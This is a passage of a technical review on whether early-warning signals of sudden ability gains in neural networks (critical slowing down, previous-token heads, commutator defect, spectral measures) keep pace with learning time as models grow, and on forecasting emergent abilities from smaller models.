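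Other reported signs of slowing or rising variance are further from being early warnings. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports slowing from about training step 100, but this slowing is in the text a model generates, whose statistics take longer to settle at intermediate levels of sampling randomness. It does not show that training itself is slowing. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) comes closer to an early warning. It measured how much a network's test accuracy varies when some of its units are randomly switched off. That variance peaks during grokking, so an alarm set at the peak would come after grokking had begun.

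### Masking by stable directions

A large network has many internal directions that a monitor could measure, and only a few may be involved in a particular change. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show how the others can hide a warning. Their observer cannot measure the critical direction X alone, only a mixture Z of X and another direction Y, which fluctuates steadily and never approaches a tipping point. Since X and Y are independent, their variances add:

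Var(Z) = σX² / (4√|λ|) + σY² / (2β)

σX² and σY² are the noise strengths of the two directions as they appear in the mixture, and β is the rate at which Y recovers. The first term rises as the tipping point approaches. The second stays constant, so the larger it is, the more the first must grow before the total changes noticeably.

Suppose σX = 1 and β = 1, the observer starts watching at λ = −0.5, and the alarm goes off when the variance is 50% above its starting value. At the alarm,

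1/(4√|λ|) + σY²/2 = 1.5 × (1/(4√0.5) + σY²/2)

Solving for λ gives √|λ| = 1/(2.12 + σY²). Dividing |λ| by its starting value of 0.5 gives the share of the distance still left:

share left = 2 / (2.12 + σY²)²

| Noise from the stable direction, σY² | Variance at the start | Variance at the alarm | Distance left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.28 | 21% |
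| 100 | 50.4 | 75.5 | 0.02% |

If λ changes at a constant rate, these percentages are also shares of the time between the first measurement and the tipping point. When σY² is large, the share left falls roughly as 1/σY⁴, so doubling σY² cuts the warning time to about a quarter.

The observer would also overestimate how much time remains. If they mistook Z for the critical direction, they would conclude from a 50% rise in variance that 44% of the distance was left, whatever the value of σY². In the last row, the true figure is about 2,000 times smaller.

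The system would probably tip before that alarm sounded. Noise can push a system out of its stable state before the state disappears, and in this equation the barrier keeping the system there shrinks as |λ|^(3/2). With 0.02% of the distance left, the barrier is about three millionths of its original height. Autocorrelation doesn't solve the problem, because the autocorrelation of Z is an average of the values for X and Y, weighted by their variances.

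Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's result concerns tipping points in general, and applying it to model size is only an illustration. Suppose a layer's activations have d dimensions with equal noise in each, only one direction is critical, and the monitor measures a direction chosen at random. On average, the critical direction accounts for 1/d of what the monitor measures. This makes σY² about d − 1, so the middle row of the table corresponds to 2 dimensions and the last row to about 100. Layers in large language models have thousands. Under these assumptions, doubling the width of a wide layer would cut the remaining notice to about a quarter of its length.

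Real networks violate all these assumptions. Noise is not equal in all directions, a larger model may use more directions for the same ability, and researchers would not choose a monitor at random. Still, measures that pool many directions could have a similar problem, because a measure dominated by strong directions could miss a change in weaker ones. In Li and colleagues' test of Pythia, the weaker directions carried the answers.

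A monitor aligned with the critical direction is unaffected by masking. The second term disappears, and the alarm comes with 44% of the distance left, no matter how many other dimensions the system has. Howe's previous-token score comes close to this ideal because it measures a part that the later ability needs. But the right direction is hard to find in advance, and Nanda and colleagues could not do so for their grokking network.

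### Changes that come too fast

According to Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, critical slowing down gives a usable warning only if random noise fluctuates much faster than the system recovers, and the system recovers much faster than outside conditions change. If recovery takes 100 steps and the approach to the tipping point takes 10,000, an observer can measure the variance many times along the way. If the approach takes only 200 steps, the system may cross the tipping point before its variance has adjusted to the changed conditions.

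Some sudden changes give little or no such warning even under perfect observation. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, distinguish three kinds:

- In a bifurcation-induced transition, the stable state itself disappears, as in the equation above. Critical slowing down comes from this loss of stability.
- In a rate-induced transition, the stable state survives but moves so fast that the system fails to follow it.
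- In a noise-induced transition, random disturbances push the system out of a state that is still stable.

Rate-induced and noise-induced transitions can occur without marked slowing.

It is unclear which kind best describes sudden learning. During a grokking plateau, the network fits its training data while weight decay slowly shrinks its parameters. This resembles a nearly settled system under a slowly changing condition. Language models resemble such a system less, because when induction heads form early in training, the loss is still falling and the model has no obvious resting state to return to.

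The absence of early successes in Barak and colleagues' million trials counts against pure noise, at least on their task.

Larger models could break the timescale condition if they learn faster, but this depends on what speeds up their learning. Recovery time in Wang, He and Cui's formula and plateau length in the norm-separation theory are both inversely proportional to the learning rate, so raising it shortens both and leaves their ratio unchanged. Stronger weight decay also shortens the plateau, and if it changes the curvature less, the plateau becomes shorter relative to the recovery time. Neither study measured how model size affects this ratio, so the idea that large models change too quickly for warning signals to appear still rests on an analogy with other systems.

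### Sharper transitions

In physics, a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the change spreads over a range of conditions, and that range narrows as the system grows. Finite-size scaling is the study of how it narrows. A typical rule is

width of transition ∝ N^(−1/ν)

where N is the size of the system and ν is a number that depends on the kind of transition. If ν were 2, a system 100 times larger would change over a range one-tenth as wide. Repeating a measurement at several sizes lets researchers distinguish a true transition, which keeps sharpening, from a gradual change that only looks steep at one size.

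*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to modular addition. The researchers measured size by the modulus p, which sets how many numbers the network has to handle, and kept the network itself unchanged. They also varied the share of possible sums used for training, and ran each combination of modulus and training share from 50 random starting points. At the end of training, they measured how strongly the network's activations concentrated in their five main directions.

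With a larger modulus, this concentration rose more steeply as the training share increased. The curves for different moduli suggested a common boundary at a training share of about 39%, or 42% in a follow-up with larger moduli. Runs differed most near this boundary, and this peak in variation kept growing with the modulus. A formula in which the peak grows without limit fitted much better than one in which it levels off (by 16.8 in the follow-up on AIC, a standard score for comparing models). The experiments did not settle whether the change is continuous or a jump between two states.

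These results do not show that larger models learn more abruptly, since Bi and colleagues varied the size of the task, not the model. They avoided changing the model's width or depth because that produces a different kind of system, which would make finite-size scaling hard to interpret. The sharpening they found appears across runs with different amounts of training data, so it does not show how quickly accuracy rises within a run.

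Larger tasks can also take either more or less time to learn. In the norm-separation experiments, the plateau shortened from 2,086 to 585 steps as the modulus rose from 53 to 127. But *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) found that near a critical point, training takes longer when the system being modelled is larger. Training time grows with the square of the system's length under plain gradient descent, but only in proportion to length with a well-tuned momentum method.

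Ping Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, varied the number of parameters from 81 to 2,001. The networks learned XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. During training, Wang let large gradients (the signals that determine how each parameter changes) spread to neighbouring parameters on an artificial graph, which sometimes set off chains of further changes called avalanches. The size of the largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. D was about 0.90 before the networks learned the rule and about 1.20 afterwards. With these exponents, a network with ten times as many parameters has a largest avalanche about 8 times as large before learning and 16 times as large afterwards.

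So the gap between the two states widens with size, at least in these tiny networks. But XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks were trained and tested on the same four, so this was not ordinary grokking. Wang cites a companion study that found the same shift in a transformer learning addition modulo 59. Even so, D can't serve as an alarm in a single run, because calculating it requires networks of several sizes. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) likewise aligns its measurements with the moment of grokking, which an observer knows only afterwards.

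If accuracy rose more steeply, an alarm that depends on the first small improvements would give less notice. An alarm that depends on a component formed thousands of training steps earlier might give as much notice as before.

In some systems, greater size makes the warning clearer. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, studied networks that fall apart as nodes are removed at random. A small network falls apart gradually, which makes the critical point hard to locate. Their warning signal measures how many more nodes become reachable when the observer adds more nodes to watch from. It rises sharply near the critical point and, in theory, without limit in an infinitely large network. The result does not apply directly to neural networks, but it shows that a transition can become sharper without its warning signal becoming weaker.

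### Leads too short to measure

Developers can miss a warning inside a model if they don't measure it often enough. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and a signal appears 300 steps before the ability, there is only a 30% chance that a checkpoint falls between the signal and the ability. Signals based on variance need more than one reading, and twenty readings at that spacing would take about 20,000 steps.

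A checkpoint of a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much storage, so developers may save checkpoints of larger models less often. If larger models also learn sooner, the time between the warning and the capability change shrinks while the gap between checkpoints grows, making the warning easier to miss.

Logging a single number at every step takes much less storage than saving frequent checkpoints. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, used the training loss to anticipate sudden spikes in the loss of transformers learning modular addition. Every 50 steps, they estimated how complex the loss had been over the previous 500. In new runs, a fall in complexity gave warning of 22 of 23 spikes within the 500 steps before each one. A simpler measure of how jagged the loss curve was gave warning of all 23.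 This shows that frequent logging can capture warnings a few hundred steps ahead that widely spaced checkpoints would miss, although a loss spike is not a new ability.

Even when every step is logged, a warning can be too short to detect. Karlov and Kravatskiy compute each estimate from 500 steps, so a signal that lasts only 50 steps would fill a tenth of the window and could be hard to see. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that correlated noise lengthens the required window in their models. This may matter for neural networks because many training methods use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and so makes successive readings less independent.

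Research on honey bees shows that a warning signal can exist in theory but be of little use in practice. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found that mathematical models of bee colonies slow down before they collapse. This slowing was detectable in simulated records of 10,000 days, but beekeepers can't collect 27 years of data under stable conditions. Real hive temperatures showed detectable signs of slowing, but these did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better.

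Averaging over many abilities could hide a signal too. Suppose an ability affects one token in 10,000 and the loss on those tokens falls by 2. The average loss then falls by only 0.0002, and any change before the ability appears is likely to be smaller still. A larger model may also acquire more abilities in the same stretch of training, which would make their separate changes harder to distinguish. This is plausible, but none of the studies described here tested averaging or checkpoint spacing at different model sizes. Measuring the model on examples of one task would reduce the problem, if the developer knows which task to watch.

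### Telling the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms predict different changes in the lead, and each suggests a different way to recover lost notice.

| Mechanism | Evidence in neural networks | Expected lead in larger models | What should recover the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster learning | Shown in small networks | Fewer steps; the share stays the same only if the signal speeds up equally | Slowing the larger model to the smaller one's pace |
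| Masking | Carried over from other systems | Shorter by both measures | A monitor aligned with the critical direction |
| Approach too fast | Carried over from other systems | Weak or missing signal in every direction | A slower approach with equally fast recovery |
| Sharper transition | Shown for larger tasks, not larger models | Shorter for signals that begin during the rise in accuracy | A signal that begins earlier |
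| Poor measurement | Plausible, but not tested at different model sizes | Short leads disappear between readings or in averages | More frequent readings on the relevant task |

Poor measurement is the easiest explanation to check, because a developer can repeat the run with more frequent readings. If the lead reappears, the original readings missed the signal. A researcher could test for faster learning by lowering the larger model's learning rate until it acquires the ability at the same step as the smaller one. If the leads still differ, size has some effect beyond learning speed. Measuring how many steps accuracy takes to rise from 10% to 90% would show whether the transition has become sharper.

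Researchers can distinguish masking from an approach that is too fast only by disturbing the model on purpose. They could take a checkpoint from just before the change, nudge its parameters in different directions, and time how long each disturbance takes to fade. If masking is the problem, recovery should be unusually slow in the critical direction even though the overall variance looks normal. If the approach is too fast, recovery shouldn't slow much in any direction.

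To test for a noise-induced change, the researcher could instead continue training several copies of the same checkpoint, each with the data in a different order. If chance disturbances trigger the change, the copies should acquire the ability at widely scattered steps, and no measurement of the shared checkpoint could have predicted the exact step for each copy.

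## The case that warning time keeps pace with learning time

If a larger model learns in the same stages as a smaller one, only faster, the warning signal and the ability should both appear sooner. The lead between them would shrink when measured in training steps but remain the same share of learning time. The most careful evidence for a stable share comes from Howe, who used the formation of previous-token heads to forecast when small language models would learn induction.

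### Forecasting induction in small models

Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which stretches of text recurred at varying distances. He varied the distances because models in his first design could copy the right token from a fixed number of places back without learning induction. He counted induction as learned once repetition lowered the loss by 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A drop of that size makes the correct token about seven times as probable.

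The 30 models with identical settings acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. As the first section described, the previous-token alarm, which tracks an internal signal, came a median of 975 steps earlier and ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they acquired induction. Some models showed small gains in copying before the change, but these gains had almost no correlation with its timing (−0.03).

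Howe then turned the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. He used 15 of the runs to measure how far the forecasts usually missed, and chose a margin meant to include the true step 90% of the time. The resulting forecast, that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, was right for all 15 remaining runs. These runs were fairly easy to forecast, since a constant guess of step 6,525 would never have been off by more than 875 steps, but Howe's margin was only 150 steps either way.

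He also tested the rule on new models, publishing it before he trained them. In the first test, the models had wider layers and saw less repetition, and the forecast was right in all 10 runs. In the second, the models learned a different artificial language, and the forecast was right in 9 of 10 runs. The median leads were 1,012 and 988 steps, close to the original 975.

### From a fixed lead to a fixed share

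The lead did not stay fixed when Howe changed the speed of learning. Halving the batch size made the gap between the warning and the ability 2.35 times as long, about the same effect as halving the learning rate. A lead of 975 steps would become about 2,300, far outside the forecast range.

The lead was steadier as a share, with the alarm at a median of 84% of the way to the ability across 80 runs. The acquisition steps in those runs differed by up to a factor of three, yet for the middle half of them the figure was between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the extremes were 73.9% and 89.8%. Turned into a forecast, the median gives

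acquisition step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

If the alarm came at step 5,500, the ability should appear at about step 6,550. If it came at step 11,000, the ability should appear at about step 13,100. The warning time would double with the learning time, from about 1,050 steps to about 2,100.

Because Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, he ran a third blind test at a new learning rate. He predicted that the ability would arrive at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and all five runs fell inside that range. The range was generous, covering nearly everything he had seen in the earlier 80 runs. For an alarm at step 5,500, it is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed-lead forecast. The actual multipliers are more impressive, because they all fell between 1.160 and 1.226, within about 3% of 1.19.

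The 84% figure depends on Howe's thresholds, since a more sensitive alarm would fire earlier. In one of his languages, previous-token heads formed even in models that could not learn induction, so he used an alarm that also required early gains in copying. The runs in that language still fell within the overall range, but another signal or ability could give a quite different figure.

Howe doesn't know why the share is so stable. He hypothesizes that different skills compete for the same parameter updates. When he designed languages that gave the model more to learn besides induction, it learned induction later and the gap grew in proportion.

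### The same order in public models

Howe also examined five Pythia models with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, some trained on deduplicated data. All of them acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens, and the previous-token score was already high one checkpoint earlier.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size (how much text the model sees at once) predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. This likely explains the common timing, since the Pythia models Howe examined all used the same batch and context sizes.

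This makes induction a useful contrast to Billa's arithmetic tasks, most of which larger models learned sooner. The training step at which models acquire induction doesn't change with size, so warning time can shrink only if the previous-token head forms later in larger models. In all five Pythia models, that head had formed by 1.07 billion tokens, so there is no sign that warning time shrinks over a sixfold increase in size.

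But the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the lead stayed the same share of learning time. Induction appeared somewhere between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. The lead was at least half of the learning time if induction appeared at the end of that interval, but may have been very short if it appeared at the beginning. For the 84% rule to hold, induction would have to appear by about 1.27 billion tokens, and no checkpoint shows whether it did. Howe reports leads of one to eight checkpoints across the five models, which gives little support to a constant share.

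The OLMo models show the same order of events, but the timing is even less precise. In a first-generation model, the previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, above the alarm threshold of 0.10, while repetition lowered the loss by only 0.71 nats. The model passed the 2-nat criterion by the next checkpoint, at 12 billion tokens. In a second-generation model, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when repetition did not lower the loss. The model showed induction by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, so the lead could have been anywhere from a small fraction of the learning time to more than 95% of it.

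*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) studied three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token. Most of the induction heads found in the finished models had formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Xu also measured how many dimensions each head's output effectively used, with a formula much like RankMe's. For every induction head sampled, this measure was high at or before the checkpoint where the head first counted as an induction head.

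"At or before" includes cases with no warning. Xu's checkpoints for Pythia 1B jump from 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens, and OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained induction heads. Xu also used the finished models to choose which heads to examine. Someone monitoring the run would not have known which heads to follow, because the set of induction heads changed a lot during training. Of all the heads that appeared in the early or final set, only about a third were in both.

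### The commutator defect

Xu's work on grokking has the most data on how a lead changes with the speed of learning. His signal, the order-dependence of two training updates, is called the commutator defect. Xu computes it in four steps:

1. Start from the model's current parameters and draw two random batches of training examples, A and B.
2. Update the model on A and then on B, and record the resulting parameters.
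3. Return to the starting point, update on B and then on A, and record the parameters again.
4. Measure the distance between the two results and divide it by the product of the lengths of the updates that A and B would each produce from the starting point.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both equal to 1, and each update subtracts a tenth of the gradient. On batch A the gradient is always (1, 0). On batch B it is (y, x), so it changes as the parameters change. Updating on A and then B gives (0.8, 0.91), while B and then A gives (0.8, 0.90). These results are 0.01 apart. Dividing that distance by the product of the two update lengths, 0.1 and about 0.14, gives a defect of about 0.7. If neither gradient depended on the parameters, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero. A large defect therefore indicates that the loss curves sharply near the current parameters.

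Xu repeats the measurement on several pairs of batches and takes the median. The alarm fires when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training. Each pair requires four gradient calculations, so a developer could feasibly check every few hundred steps.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, first tested the alarm on modular arithmetic with networks of about 290,000 parameters. In 12 runs at the usual learning rate, it fired 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on new examples reached 90%. Xu then varied the learning rate. At the slowest rate, networks took an average of 136,000 steps to generalise, and the warning time was 95% of that. At a rate 100 times faster, the share fell to 24%, and in many of the fastest runs the alarm fired only when the network was already generalising.

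The follow-up study covered the command task, called SCAN, and the bracket task, in which a network outputs the nesting depth of the brackets at each point. For all three tasks, Xu fitted the power law from the first section, lead = C × t^α, where t is the acquisition step. The last column below shows what the exponents imply if learning becomes ten times faster.

| Task | Parameters | Exponent α | Runs in the fit | Lead as a share, compared with before |
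|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 290,000 | 1.27 | 43 | 54% as large |
| SCAN | 1.5 million | 1.18 | 11 | 66% as large |
| Brackets | 150,000 | 1.13 | 14 | 74% as large |

Xu emphasises the favorable side of this result, which is that warning time is longest when training is slow and waiting is most burdensome. But the same exponents mean that warning time is shortest when training is fast, so if larger models learn faster in a way that resembles a higher learning rate, these results support the case that warnings shrink.

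In the bracket task, warning time comes closest to being a constant share of learning time. The current estimate of the exponent is 1.13 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could be 1, and an earlier fit with only three learning rates gave 0.91. In the arithmetic tasks, four operations grokked at all six learning rates. Xu ran each combination three times, which would make 72 runs if all succeeded, but he could fit only the 43 with a detectable alarm. At the highest rates the defect peaked at about 20 to 60, barely enough to set off the alarm, so the fit probably leaves out many of the runs that gave the least warning.

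### Why the power law cannot hold for long runs

For SCAN, Xu's fit is

lead = 0.149 × t^1.18

The table compares it with leads he measured in individual runs.

| Acquisition step t | Lead from the formula | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 970 (57%) | 900 (53%) |
| 4,000 | 2,650 (66%) | 2,500 (63%) |
| 14,500 | 12,100 (84%) | 13,500 (93%) |
| 27,000 | 25,200 (94%) | 25,000 (93%) |
| 115,000 | 139,600 (121%) | 112,000 (97%) |

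For learning times beyond about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than the learning time. In the slowest run, it would place the alarm about 24,600 steps before training began. The power law can describe the leads over a limited range, but a developer can't extend it to longer runs.

The alarm steps suggest a simpler description. Between the fastest and slowest SCAN runs in the table, the acquisition step rose almost 70-fold, from 1,700 to 115,000, while the alarm step rose only from 800 to 3,000. In all 11 runs, the alarm fired between steps 700 and 3,000. If it always fired at the same step c, the lead would be t − c. On a plot of logarithms, that curve has a slope of

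t / (t − c)

which is always above 1 and approaches 1 as t grows. With c = 1,500, the slope is 2 at t = 3,000 and 1.11 at t = 15,000. An alarm at a nearly fixed step would therefore produce an exponent somewhat above 1, and the lead could never exceed the learning time. In this respect, the defect on SCAN behaves much like the collapse in Billa's models.

Such an alarm can give long notice and still poorly predict when the ability will appear. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm fired at step 1,500, but one network generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three bracket runs it fired at step 200, and the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Howe's alarm gave proportionally much less notice, about 16%, but its timing closely tracked when the ability appeared.

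The bracket leads also depend heavily on the success criterion. Those three runs had to reach 98% accuracy at three evaluations in a row. Elsewhere in the study, for runs with the same random seeds and learning rate, Xu dates success from the first time accuracy reached 95%. This looser criterion moves the change to steps 600, 1,400 and 1,000, and cuts the leads from 2,700–7,300 steps to 400–1,200.

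There is some evidence that the order-dependence measured by the defect plays a part in learning. During training, a network's parameters change mainly along a few directions, and the order-dependence lies almost entirely outside them. When Xu weakened the part of each update outside those directions, arithmetic networks took 20% to 25% longer to generalise. Limiting updates to random directions at intermediate strengths had almost no effect. In the opposite experiment, he pushed networks in the direction in which the two update orders disagreed. This halved the learning time on the bracket task, had no effect on arithmetic, and prevented the SCAN network from generalising within its training budget. These results make it less likely that the defect is a coincidental signal, but they don't show that its timing would stay proportional in a larger model.

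### Spectral entropy and the spectral edge

Two other signals from grokking experiments come before the change, but no one has measured how early either appears in a large model. The first is the spectral entropy that Truong and colleagues tracked in one-layer transformers. It ranges from 0, when a network's activations lie along a single direction, to 1, when they spread equally over all directions. Their alarm fires when the entropy drops by more than 0.05 over five consecutive readings taken 200 steps apart. The average lead was 1,020 steps, about 7% of the average learning time of 14,360 steps.

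Faster learning again reduced the warning time. Networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects generalised after an average of 4,380 steps, and the alarm fired in time in only 5 of 10 runs. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the thousand-step window, which is long for such short runs. Taking readings more often might prevent some of the misses.

They also used the entropy H to forecast the time remaining:

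steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The value 0.609 is the average entropy (H) at the moment of generalisation. When H is 0.70, the formula predicts generalisation in about 4,700 steps, and when H is 0.65, in about 1,300. The paper reports an average of 12,370 steps of warning, counted from the first forecast within 20% of the truth, which an observer could identify only afterwards. The 95% margin is about 6,000 steps either way, so at H = 0.70 the network might generalise immediately or after more than 10,000 steps.

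The other signal, the spectral edge, concerns the direction training moves the parameters. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) measures how strongly several successive parameter changes line up along their main directions. The key quantity is the gap in strength between the second and third directions. This gap shrank before or during generalisation in all 24 grokking runs with weight decay, by an average factor of 33 to 43 depending on the task. Only one of the 24 comparison runs without weight decay generalised.

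Xu measured that fall from an early peak to the step at which the network generalised, so its size is not itself a lead. In one run on modular addition, a related gap in the network's weights began to close at step 1,400, the commutator defect rose at step 2,000, and the network generalised at step 3,100. That would give leads of 55% and 35% of the steps to generalisation. But another sign, the growing dominance of the strongest direction in the weights, came before generalisation in arithmetic and after it in the bracket and SCAN tasks.

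The study describes models with up to 124 million parameters, but all of its grokking runs used networks with up to about 1.5 million. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) examined the larger models, a 51-million-parameter model trained on short stories and the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Neither grokked, so Xu could only compare the spectral edge with the loss on held-out text. Which moved first depended on how many parameter changes he included. With 10 changes, the loss moved first in both models. With 20, the spectral edge moved first in the smaller model, but in GPT-2 the two moved at the same time. The spectral edge moved first in GPT-2 only with 30 changes. Xu concludes that at GPT-2's scale the spectral edge has no practical advantage over measuring the loss directly.

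### Learning speed is not model size

Nearly all the evidence for proportional warning comes from changing the learning rate, the batch size or the random starting point. Howe changed the size of his own models only once, widening the layers from 256 to 320, and he reduced the amount of repetition at the same time. The forecast still held, but a 25% increase in width is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger.

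Xu's networks range from 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters, but each size goes with a different task and design, and the exponents don't consistently rise or fall with size. In his arithmetic study, Xu also trained a few three-layer networks alongside the usual two-layer ones, but with a much lower learning rate and weaker weight decay. The three-layer networks took about 570,000 steps to generalise. Xu gives their lead both as about 558,000 steps, which would be 98% of the learning time, and as 55% of it, so the comparison would have no clear result even if the training settings had matched.

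Changing the learning rate is also an especially lenient test of whether the share stays constant. When the rate is already low, halving it makes each step about half as long, and the model follows nearly the same path in about twice as many steps. An event that came 84% of the way through the original run would still come 84% of the way through the longer one. Smaller batches also make each update noisier, so Howe's batch-size result is somewhat more informative. A larger model has different components and may follow a different path.

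The share could then rise or fall. Howe's alarm uses the highest previous-token score of any head in the first layer. A larger model has more heads, so one of them might cross the threshold earlier and lengthen the lead. But the model might also form the induction head faster once the previous-token head exists, which would shorten the lead. The Pythia results don't rule out either possibility.

Billa found that leads shrink across a wide range of model sizes, but this doesn't refute Howe, because their signals are so different. Billa's is a collapse common to every task, while Howe's is the previous-token head, a component that induction needs. A lead proportional to learning time is more plausible when the signal is a component the ability needs, but so far the evidence for it comes from one ability in models of nearly the same size.

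Researchers could repeat Howe's experiment at several widths and depths, keeping the language and alarm threshold the same and measuring frequently. If the alarm still came at about 84% in models 10 and 100 times larger, the case for proportional warning would be much stronger. Howe ran all his experiments on a single consumer graphics card, so the first steps up in size should be affordable.

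## The case for forecasting from smaller models instead

An internal warning can come only after training has begun, and Howe's came 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. To get earlier warnings, some researchers study smaller models that already exist. If these show what a larger model will be able to do, a developer could know before starting the large training run. This works only if abilities change predictably with model size, and early reports suggested that many don't.

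### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper compares models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On an emergent task, performance stays close to random guessing as compute grows, then rises sharply past some threshold.

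One of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing when given one example of the task. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training objective. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as many, later did better than guessing without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

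Thresholds also differ between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models started to succeed at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰ under all-or-nothing scoring.

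| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of right answers stays near zero and then shoots up. To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For an answer of L tokens, that gives

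accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

where c and a are positive constants. Longer answers push the rise towards larger models. If a were 0.5, an answer ten times as long would reach the same accuracy only in a model 100 times as large.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size, but performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed correcting. Larger test sets also showed that the small models got some answers right. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but it should get about ten right out of 10,000.

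In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out real jumps, and some jumps remain when the metric changes. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found a jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when they scored models by the probability of the right answer. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found the same for MMLU and arithmetic across 56 models, although performance on questions in Persian became smooth.

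Some thresholds come from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which increases with the problem's difficulty. Better scoring would not let a model with too few layers solve it.

### Why a smooth metric may not date the ability

Even with a smooth metric, a developer still has to convert it into a prediction of when the ability will appear, and small errors grow in the conversion. Suppose a developer forecasts that the next model will get 90% of tokens right, and it gets 95% right. For ten-token answers, the developer would expect 35% accuracy and get 60%. The conversion also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they are not. Wei and colleagues checked the loss on six emergent tasks and found that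 it improved even in models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they could not tell from the improvement where the threshold would be.

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The probability a model gives the right answer may rise predictably with compute, but its choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. If the right answer's probability rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer's rises from 5% to 25%, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

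The 2024 study measured this effect in five model families. On one science benchmark, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the researchers compared the right answer only with the other options. Scoring by accuracy weakened the relationship further. Switching to the Brier score, a smooth measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth, did not restore it.

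Averages can also hide progress. Wu and Lo sorted questions by how well small models did on them. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse before it got better. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse, then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until both were rising. One hard question asked where heat "doesn't" flow, and small models tended to favour the answer that would be right without the negation.

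Wu and Lo used this pattern to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two extrapolations. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this captured the rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to overall accuracy. But they chose the curves' shapes after seeing how performance changed across all the models, including those above the threshold, which a developer facing a new task could not do.

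### Fine-tuning smaller models on the task

Snell and colleagues found a more direct way to get information from models that still fail. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. It lets weaker models succeed at a task that only stronger ones can do from a prompt, and more examples bring success to still weaker models. The method uses this shift in four steps:

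1. Collect checkpoints that are too weak to do the task from a prompt, and record each one's pretraining loss, meaning its loss on general text.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data.
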